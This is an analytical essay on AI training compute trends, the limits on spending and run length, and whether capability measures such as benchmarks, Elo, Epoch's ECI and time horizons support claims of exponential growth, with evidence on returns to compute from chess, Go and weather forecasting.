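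Some still argue that growth is accelerating. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an online post, adds a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and finds that it falls close to his curve. On that curve, the doubling time in 2023 was about 11 months and still shrinking, and compute would become roughly 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about ten times on an ordinary exponential. The author argues that shorter series mislead because they capture only the late, slow stage of one technology. But he fitted the curve by eye, and a former chip designer replied with figures that suggest growth is slowing. Price-performance took six years from 1997 to improve 100-fold, nine years to do so again, and eleven years the third time, so the doubling time lengthened from about 11 months to 16 and then 20.

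The last of these agrees with Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips, whose performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years, or about 20 months, since 2023. This growth was uneven, as price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Better chips also do not always make compute cheaper to rent. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply.

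### The growth of training compute

The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster than any of these hardware measures. OpenAI's 2018 post "AI and Compute" drew wide attention to this trend. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, which is roughly elevenfold growth a year. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) might be near.

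The researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2019) that the same data also support the opposite conclusion. People already knew how much AI had improved, so if the improvement had taken more compute than they thought, each unit of compute had contributed less. For example, if capability doubles in a year when compute seems to double too, the implied power law has an exponent of 1. If compute actually grew tenfold, the exponent is only 0.3. Faster growth in compute also meant that companies would reach the limits of money and hardware sooner.

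Garfinkel notes that when research spending rises quickly in other fields, such as the search for new drugs, observers usually treat it as a sign of trouble. In AI, it could be a hopeful sign if there is some threshold, such as the compute of a human brain, at which developers could rapidly build far more capable systems. He thinks each step of that argument is hard to establish. The OpenAI data showed how fast the best-funded projects were increasing their use of compute, but not what the added compute achieved, how much compute a typical researcher had, or how long the growth could last.

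Epoch AI analysed models released up to May 2024 and found that compute growth among the ten largest slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. If OpenAI's rate had continued for another seven years, the largest runs would have used about 700 times more compute than at this slower rate. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from an enormous number of simulated games. Epoch AI excludes it as an outlier because most of its compute went into playing those games, but the slowdown remains even without it.

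A plausible explanation, which Epoch AI offers tentatively, is that researchers in the early 2010s used only a small part of the hardware available to them, so they could scale up quickly until runs above about 10^22 FLOP required specially built clusters. Epoch AI also tested whether growth was accelerating towards infinity. For the largest models, that curve fitted worse than a simple exponential in every resampling of the data.

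The training compute of notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024. Epoch AI attributes this high rate to their low starting point, from which they caught up with the largest models of other kinds around 2020. After mid-2020, the compute of the ten largest language models grew about fivefold a year. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1,700 times the compute used for GPT-3 five years earlier, or growth of 4.3-fold a year.

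Developers now seldom publish how much compute they use to train their models. Rough outside estimates for the largest models of 2026 go up to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A new model doesn't always use more compute than the last. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less in the final training run of GPT-5 than in that of GPT-4.5, although it probably used more for GPT-5 in total, including experiments.

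### How much of the growth comes from spending

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training the largest models has risen 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year. Together, these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI measures directly.

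Longer training runs account for part of the increase in cost, since using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The remaining 2.5-fold annual growth in cost (3.5 divided by 1.4) comes from companies spending more per month of training, mainly on larger clusters of chips.

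| Source of growth | Per year | Over five years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute per dollar | 1.49-fold | 7-fold | 24% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4-fold | 5-fold | 20% |
| More spending per month of training | 2.5-fold | 98-fold | 56% |
| All three together | 5.2-fold | About 3,900-fold | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the three factors multiply. Spending in its two forms accounts for about 76% of the growth. Over five years, better hardware alone would have increased training compute sevenfold, and higher spending alone more than 500-fold. The shares are approximate because the figures cover slightly different periods, but spending is also the larger part in Genewein and colleagues' breakdown.

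Epoch AI has also split the growth in AI training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips per run rose 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. By this method too, the faster chips that came from Moore's law and its successors account for only about a quarter of the growth. Most of it came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

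### Limits to longer runs

Companies have an incentive not to let training runs grow much longer than they are now. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows a longer training time, d, but means using older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to d·e^(−gd), which is greatest when d equals 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together. That makes g about 1.4 per year and the best length about 8.6 months, so a longer run ending on the same date would produce a worse model.

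On current trends, training runs will reach this length around May 2027, with an estimated range of August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.7-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold. Developers could make up the difference by expanding their clusters faster, but spending would then have to rise even more steeply.

### Limits to spending

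The leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world total for a few more years by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their share would double within two and a half years and pass 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than the world total.

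Capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of what the world economy produces. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year, fourfold annual growth in the total supply of computing power requires spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would have to reach $7 trillion in 2029, $19 trillion in 2030 and about $140 trillion in 2032, more than the world now produces in a year. Growth could continue at this rate for that long only if AI made the economy grow at an unprecedented rate.

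Companies may run short of money well before then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find investors to continue at the same pace. Rising sales make this easier. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for instance, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but no company can keep tripling its revenue every three months.

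### The position in late 2026

The leading companies were still expanding quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending was growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the total compute shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison.

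The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the compute of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site in January 2028 would have about 5 million H100 equivalents, but the largest that Epoch lists for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. Builders can still announce or enlarge other sites, but they have little time left to finish them by then, since a site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build.

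Electrical power is another constraint. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the demand of New York State. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the growth in power for the largest training runs at about twofold a year, half the growth rate of their compute. Compute grows faster than power because chips are becoming more efficient, the arithmetic uses less precise numbers, and runs are getting longer. But training runs are approaching their best length, and numbers can lose only so many digits before the arithmetic stops being useful.

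In its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI says the trends in training compute and cost will likely continue through 2030. It was less confident in its May analysis of company spending, where it expected that within a few years the leading developers would slow their growth, take over most of the industry's compute, or both. Compute would keep growing under either forecast, because companies can add chips every year on a constant budget and each new generation of chips provides more computing power for the money. But if spending on training runs stopped rising and only price-performance improved, at the present rate of 1.49-fold a year, a thousandfold increase in training compute would take about 17 years instead of a little over four. Any gain in capability that depends on such an increase would also take about four times as long.

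## What it would mean for capability to grow exponentially

Saying that training compute grows fivefold a year makes sense because compute is a count of operations, and a count of zero means no compute. Capability has no such count, so whether it makes sense to say that capability grows exponentially, or even that it accelerates, depends on the kind of scale people use to measure it.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

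In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified measurement scales by the conclusions we can draw from their numbers. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Someone who numbers a lukewarm, a warm and a hot bath 1, 2 and 3 could equally well number them 1, 2 and 10.

On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences. The step from 20° to 30° is half as large as the step from 100° to 120°, and this remains true in Fahrenheit. A ratio scale also has a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 200 kelvins is twice as hot as 100 kelvins. But 20°C is only 3.5% hotter than 10°C, not twice as hot, because the two temperatures are 293 and 283 kelvins.

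Whether something is accelerating depends on the sizes of successive gains, and comparing those requires at least an interval scale. Suppose a test shows only that each of four models is better than the one before. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would fit this result and make progress look steady. Scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8 would fit equally well but make progress look as if it were accelerating, and scores of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.9 would make it look as if it were slowing down.

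Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, so measuring it requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. An oven that warms from 10°C to 20°C and then to 40°C seems to double in temperature twice. In Fahrenheit the same readings are 50°, 68° and 104°, so the temperature rises by factors of 1.36 and 1.53. On both scales, the second rise is twice as large as the first. An interval scale like these can therefore show that each generation of machines improves on the last by twice the previous margin, but not that one machine is twice as capable as another.

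### Benchmark percentages

A benchmark's percentage score is a ratio scale for counting correct answers, but people use benchmarks to judge an underlying ability. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an EA Forum post, Gregory Lewis (2026) gives the example of two people who score six and four out of ten on a mathematics test. The first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would conclude that he is 50% better.

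Floors and ceilings distort the scores further. Ho and colleagues note that random guessing scores about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and that errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Two strong models may both get nearly everything right on an easy test, which hides the difference between them.

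Between a benchmark's floor and ceiling, the size of a gain depends on which questions the designers chose. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* again uses the example of FrontierMath, which has 300 problems. A model that solves 60 more problems than its predecessor gains 20 percentage points, whether it has become better at mathematics in general or has learned one technique that 60 similar problems require. It can even be unclear which of two models is more capable, because one may solve more of the ordinary problems and the other more of the hardest.

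The value of a percentage point also varies with the task. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where the last fraction of a per cent matters most, with a machine that attempts scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which chess players have used for decades, have a more definite unit. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

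P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If there are no draws, P is the probability that A wins, and A's odds of winning are 10^((R_A − R_B)/400) to 1. A 400-point lead gives A odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead gives A a 64% chance of winning.

Elo ratings form an interval scale. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. But 10^(R/400), where R is the rating, forms a ratio scale. Statisticians call this a player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. A player with zero strength always loses, and doubling a player's strength, which takes about 120 points, doubles the odds of beating any opponent. If a program gains 400 points every ten years, it is correct to say both that its rating grows linearly and that its strength grows exponentially, tenfold per decade.

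But large odds can come from small differences. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob and that both apply for the same jobs. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose her only slightly more often than Bob. Her odds of being hired depend on how well employers can judge productivity, even though hers is the same in both cases. Games differ in the same way, because luck matters more in backgammon than in chess. Winning is at least close to what people mean by being good at a game, but in most other work there is no opponent to beat.

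Benchmark scores can also be turned into odds. A model that answers half the questions correctly has odds of one to one, and a model that answers a third has odds of one to two, so by this measure the first is twice as strong. Lewis accepts this as a true ratio of performance on those questions, but not of the ability they are supposed to test.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

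score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the capability of a model, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI, and D is the difficulty of a benchmark. Ho and colleagues use the logistic function σ, an S-shaped curve that gives a score of 50% when C equals D. The slope α determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

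| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Epoch AI observes only the scores, so it estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, by searching for the values that best reproduce those scores. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current data cover 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap, the method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

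The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged. Doubling them all and halving every slope has the same result. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original units of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 2.65. The 15% difference between 130 and 150 depends on the choice of scale, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

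Raising e to the power of the score does not produce a ratio scale either, because the result depends on the index's arbitrary unit. On the published index, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would make GPT-5 about 485 million times as capable. In the original units, the gap is 0.7 to 0.8, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5 would be about twice as capable. The power law that Cunningham and colleagues derived from the index also depends on the unit. Its exponent is 6.5 on the published index but about 0.2 in the original units. Returns to compute therefore seem to increase or to diminish steeply depending on the unit, which Epoch AI chose for convenience.

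### Where the intervals come from

The index could still be an interval scale, but the size of its intervals comes from the logistic curve. Solving the formula for capability gives

C = D + (1/α)·ln(s / (1 − s)),

where s is the score and ln the natural logarithm. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model gains one unit by going from 50% to 73%, another by going from 73% to 88%, and a third by going from 88% to 95%. The curve thus makes 7 percentage points near the top worth as much as 23 in the middle.

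Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. On that line, the 23 points count for about three times as much as the 7. Both versions fitted the data about equally well, accounting for roughly 87% of the variation in scores. In chess, game results settled a similar choice between curves. According to Lewis, rating systems adopted the logistic curve because weak players beat strong ones more often than the earlier curve predicted. Scores at the extremes of AI benchmarks are too noisy to settle the choice this way.

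Lewis expects a different curve to change the gaps between particular models but leave the long-run trend much the same. He objects more strongly to the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its slope and difficulty. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should share one. If the curves could bend differently as benchmarks get harder, the same scores would be consistent with steady, accelerating or slowing progress, and would show only how the models rank.

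Benchmarks also change as models do, because designers want tests that separate current models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. He suspects this helped produce an apparent acceleration in 2024, but calls his evidence far from conclusive.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The fitting procedure does not test this, since it uses no data on what impresses people. The limited evidence available is against the claim. In a version of the analysis that includes older models, Ho and colleagues found a gap of about 0.6 units between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about 1 unit between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although many people found the second step less impressive. They suggest that sparse data on older models,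 or the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, may explain the mismatch. Lewis thinks the mismatch shows that the intervals on the scale come from the assumptions.

### The missing y-axis

The ECI of the best models rises in a nearly straight line over time, while their time horizon rises exponentially. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled people's working time, that it completes half the time. Lewis argues that the two curves are nearly the same picture with different vertical axes, even though one looks steady and the other explosive, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

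The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to the two measures supports the first part of his argument:

time horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58).

C accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Each additional unit of C multiplies the horizon by 40, so linear growth in C corresponds to exponential growth in task length. When Epoch AI introduced the measure, a doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 points on the published index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* converts in the other direction, taking the logarithm of time horizons to put them on an "approximately linear scale".

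The two measures agree partly because of how researchers calculate them. METR, the organisation that introduced time horizons, fits the same kind of logistic curve to its results, using the logarithm of task length as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the capability. METR timed people on real tasks, so the exponential is not simply built into its definition. But Lewis suggests that the exponential may have more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder. An adult recalls a multiplication table in seconds but might need weeks with a textbook to answer one question from a doctoral exam. Differences in skill also seem to multiply the time. On tasks from METR's own code, its staff were about ten times faster than the people it had hired to set the times. If this explanation is right, steady gains in ability would appear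 as exponential gains in task length.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Lewis notes that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, Opus 4.6 would have added 426 minutes of capability, more than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. He finds this implausible for a version update. If the horizon is instead based on tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the update would have added only about 40% as much as everything before it, though other updates give similarly odd results.

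Lewis's example shows how unfamiliar such a scale would be, but it does not prove the scale wrong. Any quantity that more than doubles has grown by more than its whole previous size. O'Neill and colleagues cite this property of exponential growth as a reason people underestimate it. Lewis allows that impressions of ability may be logarithmic, as impressions of brightness and loudness roughly are, so intuition cannot settle which axis is right.

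### Choosing a measure that matters

One reply to Lewis is that nobody needs a scale of general capability. A commenter on his post recommends starting from tangible outcomes, such as the chance that a model solves a problem that takes a skilled person a week, and testing those directly. Lewis largely agrees, and considers economic measures the least bad summary. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is.

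The table compares the units of the main measures.

| Measure | What one unit means | Type of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | One hundredth of the marks | Ratio for marks, roughly ordinal for ability |
| Elo rating | A fixed factor in the odds of winning | Interval; the odds themselves form a ratio scale |
| ECI | One twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | Interval if all benchmarks follow the same curve, otherwise ordinal |
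| Time horizon | A minute of a skilled person's working time | Ratio for task length |
| Revenue | One dollar | Ratio for sales |

Odds, task length and revenue can all grow exponentially in the full sense, so the second premise of the argument from compute is true of them. A forecaster who names one of these quantities also makes a claim that others can check. This is why Vaintrob is more comfortable with time horizons than Lewis is. But a trend in one of these quantities can still be unreliable. Another reader points out that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal that of the rest of the world economy in about three years.

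Another defence is that the various measures tend to rise together. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a reader compares this with intelligence tests, where people who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. Lewis accepts that this correlation supports the idea of a general ability and helps to rank models, but it gives no reason to trust the size of the gaps between them. One of Vaintrob's readers asks whether a trend that has been straight so far might predict well even on a distorted axis. It might, but it would predict only a future score, and someone would still have to work out what a model with that score could do.

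The history of temperature measurement offers some hope of a better scale for capability. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so early thermometers gave different readings between their fixed points until physicists developed a theory of heat that explained what the thermometers were measuring. AI has no comparable theory yet. Even on a perfect scale, equal steps would not all be equally important. As one of Lewis's readers notes, cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature.

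### "200 times more capable"

O'Neill and colleagues claim that AI systems will be 200 times more capable than GPT-5 by 2030, but that figure depends on how capability is measured. They measure it by the length of the tasks that models complete with 80% success, and extrapolate a trend in which that length doubles every seven months. At that rate, a 200-fold increase takes 7.6 doublings, or about four and a half years from GPT-5's release in August 2025.

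This makes sense as a forecast of task length. At 80% success, GPT-5 could handle tasks that take people a little under half an hour. Tasks 200 times as long would take up to 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. But models that could handle those tasks would be "200 times more capable" only if capability were proportional to task length. If it were proportional to the square root of task length, they would be 14 times as capable, and capability would double every 14 months instead of every seven. At 5 ECI points per doubling of task length, they would score about 38 points more than GPT-5, which is less than twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

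The same forecast puts the models of 2030 at 5,000 times GPT-4, which implies that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. But O'Neill and colleagues also report scores from a framework that assesses AI in ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, so by that measure GPT-5 is about twice as capable as GPT-4, and no future model could be more than 1.75 times as capable as GPT-5.

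## Returns to computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding

The third premise is that capability rises at least as fast as a power of compute. This premise is easiest to test in fields where people have recorded both for decades. The longest such records cover board games and weather forecasting.

### Early statements of logarithmic returns

Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of the chip maker Philips Semiconductors, asked in *High speed* (1999) what the average consumer would gain from endless increases in computing power. He is known for a "law of usefulness", which holds that usefulness is the logarithm of technology.

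The essay *How can a society survive twenty-five years of exponential technology growth?*, in the electronics magazine Elektor, uses the same relation to explain why people cope so easily with fast technical change. Transport took centuries to become about a thousand times faster, from a horse cart that covers 30 kilometres in a day to a supersonic aeroplane that covers them in a minute. Information technology improved at least as much within 25 years without confusing its users, so the essay concludes that they must have experienced the progress as linear.

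This argument rests on impressions, and the law does not define a unit of usefulness. For a computer with 128 MB of memory to become twice as useful, its memory must grow to about 16,000 MB if we count in megabytes, but to about 17 million MB if we count in kilobytes. The law therefore gives only an interval scale, on which we can compare differences in usefulness but not ratios. The blog post *Classen's law* (2009) uses the law to argue against the singularity, because usefulness could grow exponentially only if technology grew double exponentially. The price-performance of recent chips has not grown that fast.

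Ed Felten made a similar argument in 2018 using measured data. In his second post for Princeton CITP, he showed that the Elo ratings of the best chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially. He reasoned that if designing better machines is like playing chess, machines that design their successors would improve only slightly faster than linearly.

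### Five records of compute and performance

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) estimated the returns to compute in five fields by fitting a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute in each.

| Field | Data points | Gain with ten times the compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
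| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | Error falls by 0.30 to 0.36°F | 73% to 94% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The chess data run from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Compute, measured as the number of positions a program examines per second, grew by 38% a year, while ratings rose by about 38 points a year. The chess result agrees with a rule of thumb used by Deep Blue's builders, that each tenfold increase in speed adds 200 points. The Go analysis starts in 1990 because earlier programmers left few records of their hardware. Compute accounts for only half of the variation in Go performance.

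The weather data come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Its three-day forecasts of daily maximum and minimum temperatures were off by an average of 5.8°F in 1972 and 3.0°F in 2017. From 1956 to 2017, its computing capacity grew nearly a trillion-fold. Based on the fitted lines, a five-day forecast became as accurate as a three-day forecast had been before when compute increased about 700-fold, or about 27-fold for each extra day.

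The other two results rest on weaker data. Proteins are chains of molecules that fold into complicated shapes, which researchers compete to predict in a contest called CASP. Judges compare each prediction with the shape found by experiment and score the match from 0 to 100. Thompson and colleagues searched about 200 papers from the contest but could work out how much computing power was used for only five methods, two of which were versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold.

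For oil, they planned to compare four companies. They report that returns differ substantially between the companies, but publish an estimate only for BP. They dropped two of the others for lack of data and Chevron because its records looked unreliable. The BP estimate also depends on a large correction for the easy sites running out, which they estimate lowered drilling success at constant compute by 14 percentage points a year. By these estimates, the 200,000-fold growth in BP's compute between 1999 and 2020 would have added about 230 percentage points to the success rate, and the harder sites would have removed about 290. A small error in either trend would therefore change the result greatly.

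### The chess result as odds

Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear improvement takes exponentially more compute. For chess and Go, this conclusion depends on measuring improvement on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic in the odds of winning. A 242-point lead corresponds to odds of 10^(242/400), or about 4 to 1. If ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 4, the odds are proportional to compute to the power 0.6, because 10^0.6 is about 4. The table shows how a program that gains compute at this rate performs against its original version.

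| Compute | Elo gain | Odds against the original | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 968 | 263 to 1 | 99.6% |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of Elo points. If compute grows exponentially, the Elo rating therefore rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially and the score levels off. With compute growing by 38% a year, the odds would double about every three and a half years.

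The exponent differs in other games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play Hex, where two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A program with twice the compute of its opponent won about two-thirds of the games, which is odds of 2 to 1, so the odds are proportional to compute. In chess, an exponent of 0.6 gives a program with twice the compute only about 60% of the points. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, also found power laws in Connect Four and Pentago.

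In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepts that his straight line would become an exponential if he plotted odds instead of ratings. He prefers Elo as the natural measure because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide. This shows that the scale is convenient for sorting human players, but not that a rise from 3,000 to 3,200 is as large an advance in intelligence as one from 1,000 to 1,200.

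*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right scale for measuring capability depends on what the user needs. Someone who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from a stronger program once a cheap phone can defeat the world champion. Measured by the odds of winning, however, a program whose compute grows faster can keep increasing its lead over one whose compute grows more slowly, at least until it reaches perfect play.

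Weather forecasts are stronger evidence of diminishing returns, because their error is measured in degrees, a scale that is not logarithmic and on which zero means no error. Even so, the data do not establish that returns are logarithmic. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, which explain 92% of the variation in three-day forecasts, compared with 94% for the logarithmic curve. Neither curve is clearly better, and the percentages are not strictly comparable, because one refers to the error and the other to its logarithm. A logarithmic curve must also fail eventually, because with enough computing power it would predict an error below zero.

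The power law for three-day forecasts has an exponent of only about 0.036, so halving the error takes roughly 300 million times the compute. At the 51% annual growth in NOAA's computing power, that increase would take about 47 years. The third premise may therefore be true of weather forecasting, but with an exponent so small that even exponential growth in compute brings slow progress.

### Why the returns are low

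A chess program chooses a move by examining possible continuations and judging the positions they lead to. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means examining a million. With b possible moves per turn, a program that examines N positions can look about log N / log b moves ahead, so its search depth grows logarithmically with computing power. Good programs skip moves that cannot affect their choice, which lowers the effective b to about 5 or 6, but depth still grows logarithmically.

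This explains how deep a program searches but not its rating, which also depends on how much each extra move of depth helps. Early estimates put the gain at about 250 points for each move of depth, or 100 for each doubling of speed. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz had the program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself at depths from 5 to 12 and found diminishing returns to deeper search. A contributor to the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength* puts the gain for modern programs at only about 50 points per move of depth, but these programs search more selectively and often need less than twice the time to go one move deeper.

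Go is much harder to search than chess. After each player has made one move, there are 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go. Go programs became strong through methods that sample promising continuations, and later through neural networks that evaluate positions, so the similar figures of 242 and 246 points may be a coincidence.

Weather models have diminishing returns for another reason. They divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how neighbouring cells affect each other. Halving the width, length and height of the cells takes about eight times the compute, so resolution grows roughly as the cube root of compute and can grow exponentially if compute does. But small errors in the initial measurements also grow roughly exponentially during the forecast. Reducing them by a given factor therefore extends the useful forecast by a fixed amount of time, until errors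 at the smallest scales set a limit.

### How much of the improvement compute caused

Computing power explains 49% to 94% of the variation in performance in the five fields, but these figures measure only correlation. NOAA's computing power grew so steadily that the year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in its logarithm. Anything else that improved steadily over those decades, such as satellite observations or the equations in the models, would also correlate closely with forecast accuracy.

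Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim mainly on engineers' experiments. For example, before NOAA buys a faster computer, its staff can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and check whether the forecast improves. They add that organisations would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that did not help. These are good reasons to believe that compute contributed, but not that it contributed as much as the fitted lines imply. Thompson and colleagues attribute the gains to compute together with the new algorithms needed to use it.

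They also compared changes in compute with changes in performance from one observation to the next, which removes the shared upward trend. The estimate for Go fell only slightly, to 209 points. The estimate for chess fell from 242 to 93, with a standard error of 55, so the true effect could be zero. The effect on three-day forecasts fell to 0.21°F, and the effects on longer forecasts were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This test is strict because programmers may need years to make full use of a new computer.

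Experiments with a single program better separate the effects of computing power and algorithms. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, ran the chess program Stockfish 8 at reduced speeds. Its rating fell from about 3,400 on a modern processor to 2,850, Garry Kasparov's level, at the speed of a 1994 desktop computer. Compute alone therefore has a large effect, averaging about 170 points for each tenfold increase. But Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach the same level in 1997, and Hippke estimates that better algorithms were equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times more compute.

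The rating gain per doubling of compute shrinks as compute grows, which the average does not show. When testers doubled the number of positions that Houdini 3, a program from 2013, could examine per move, its rating rose by 303 points at the lowest count and by 79 at the highest. These gains correspond to exponents of about 2.5 and 0.66 for the growth of the odds with compute. A later test of Stockfish 8 at a high count found a gain of only 14 points per doubling, or an exponent of about 0.12. The historical line probably stayed straight because programmers kept replacing programs that had begun to gain little from more compute.

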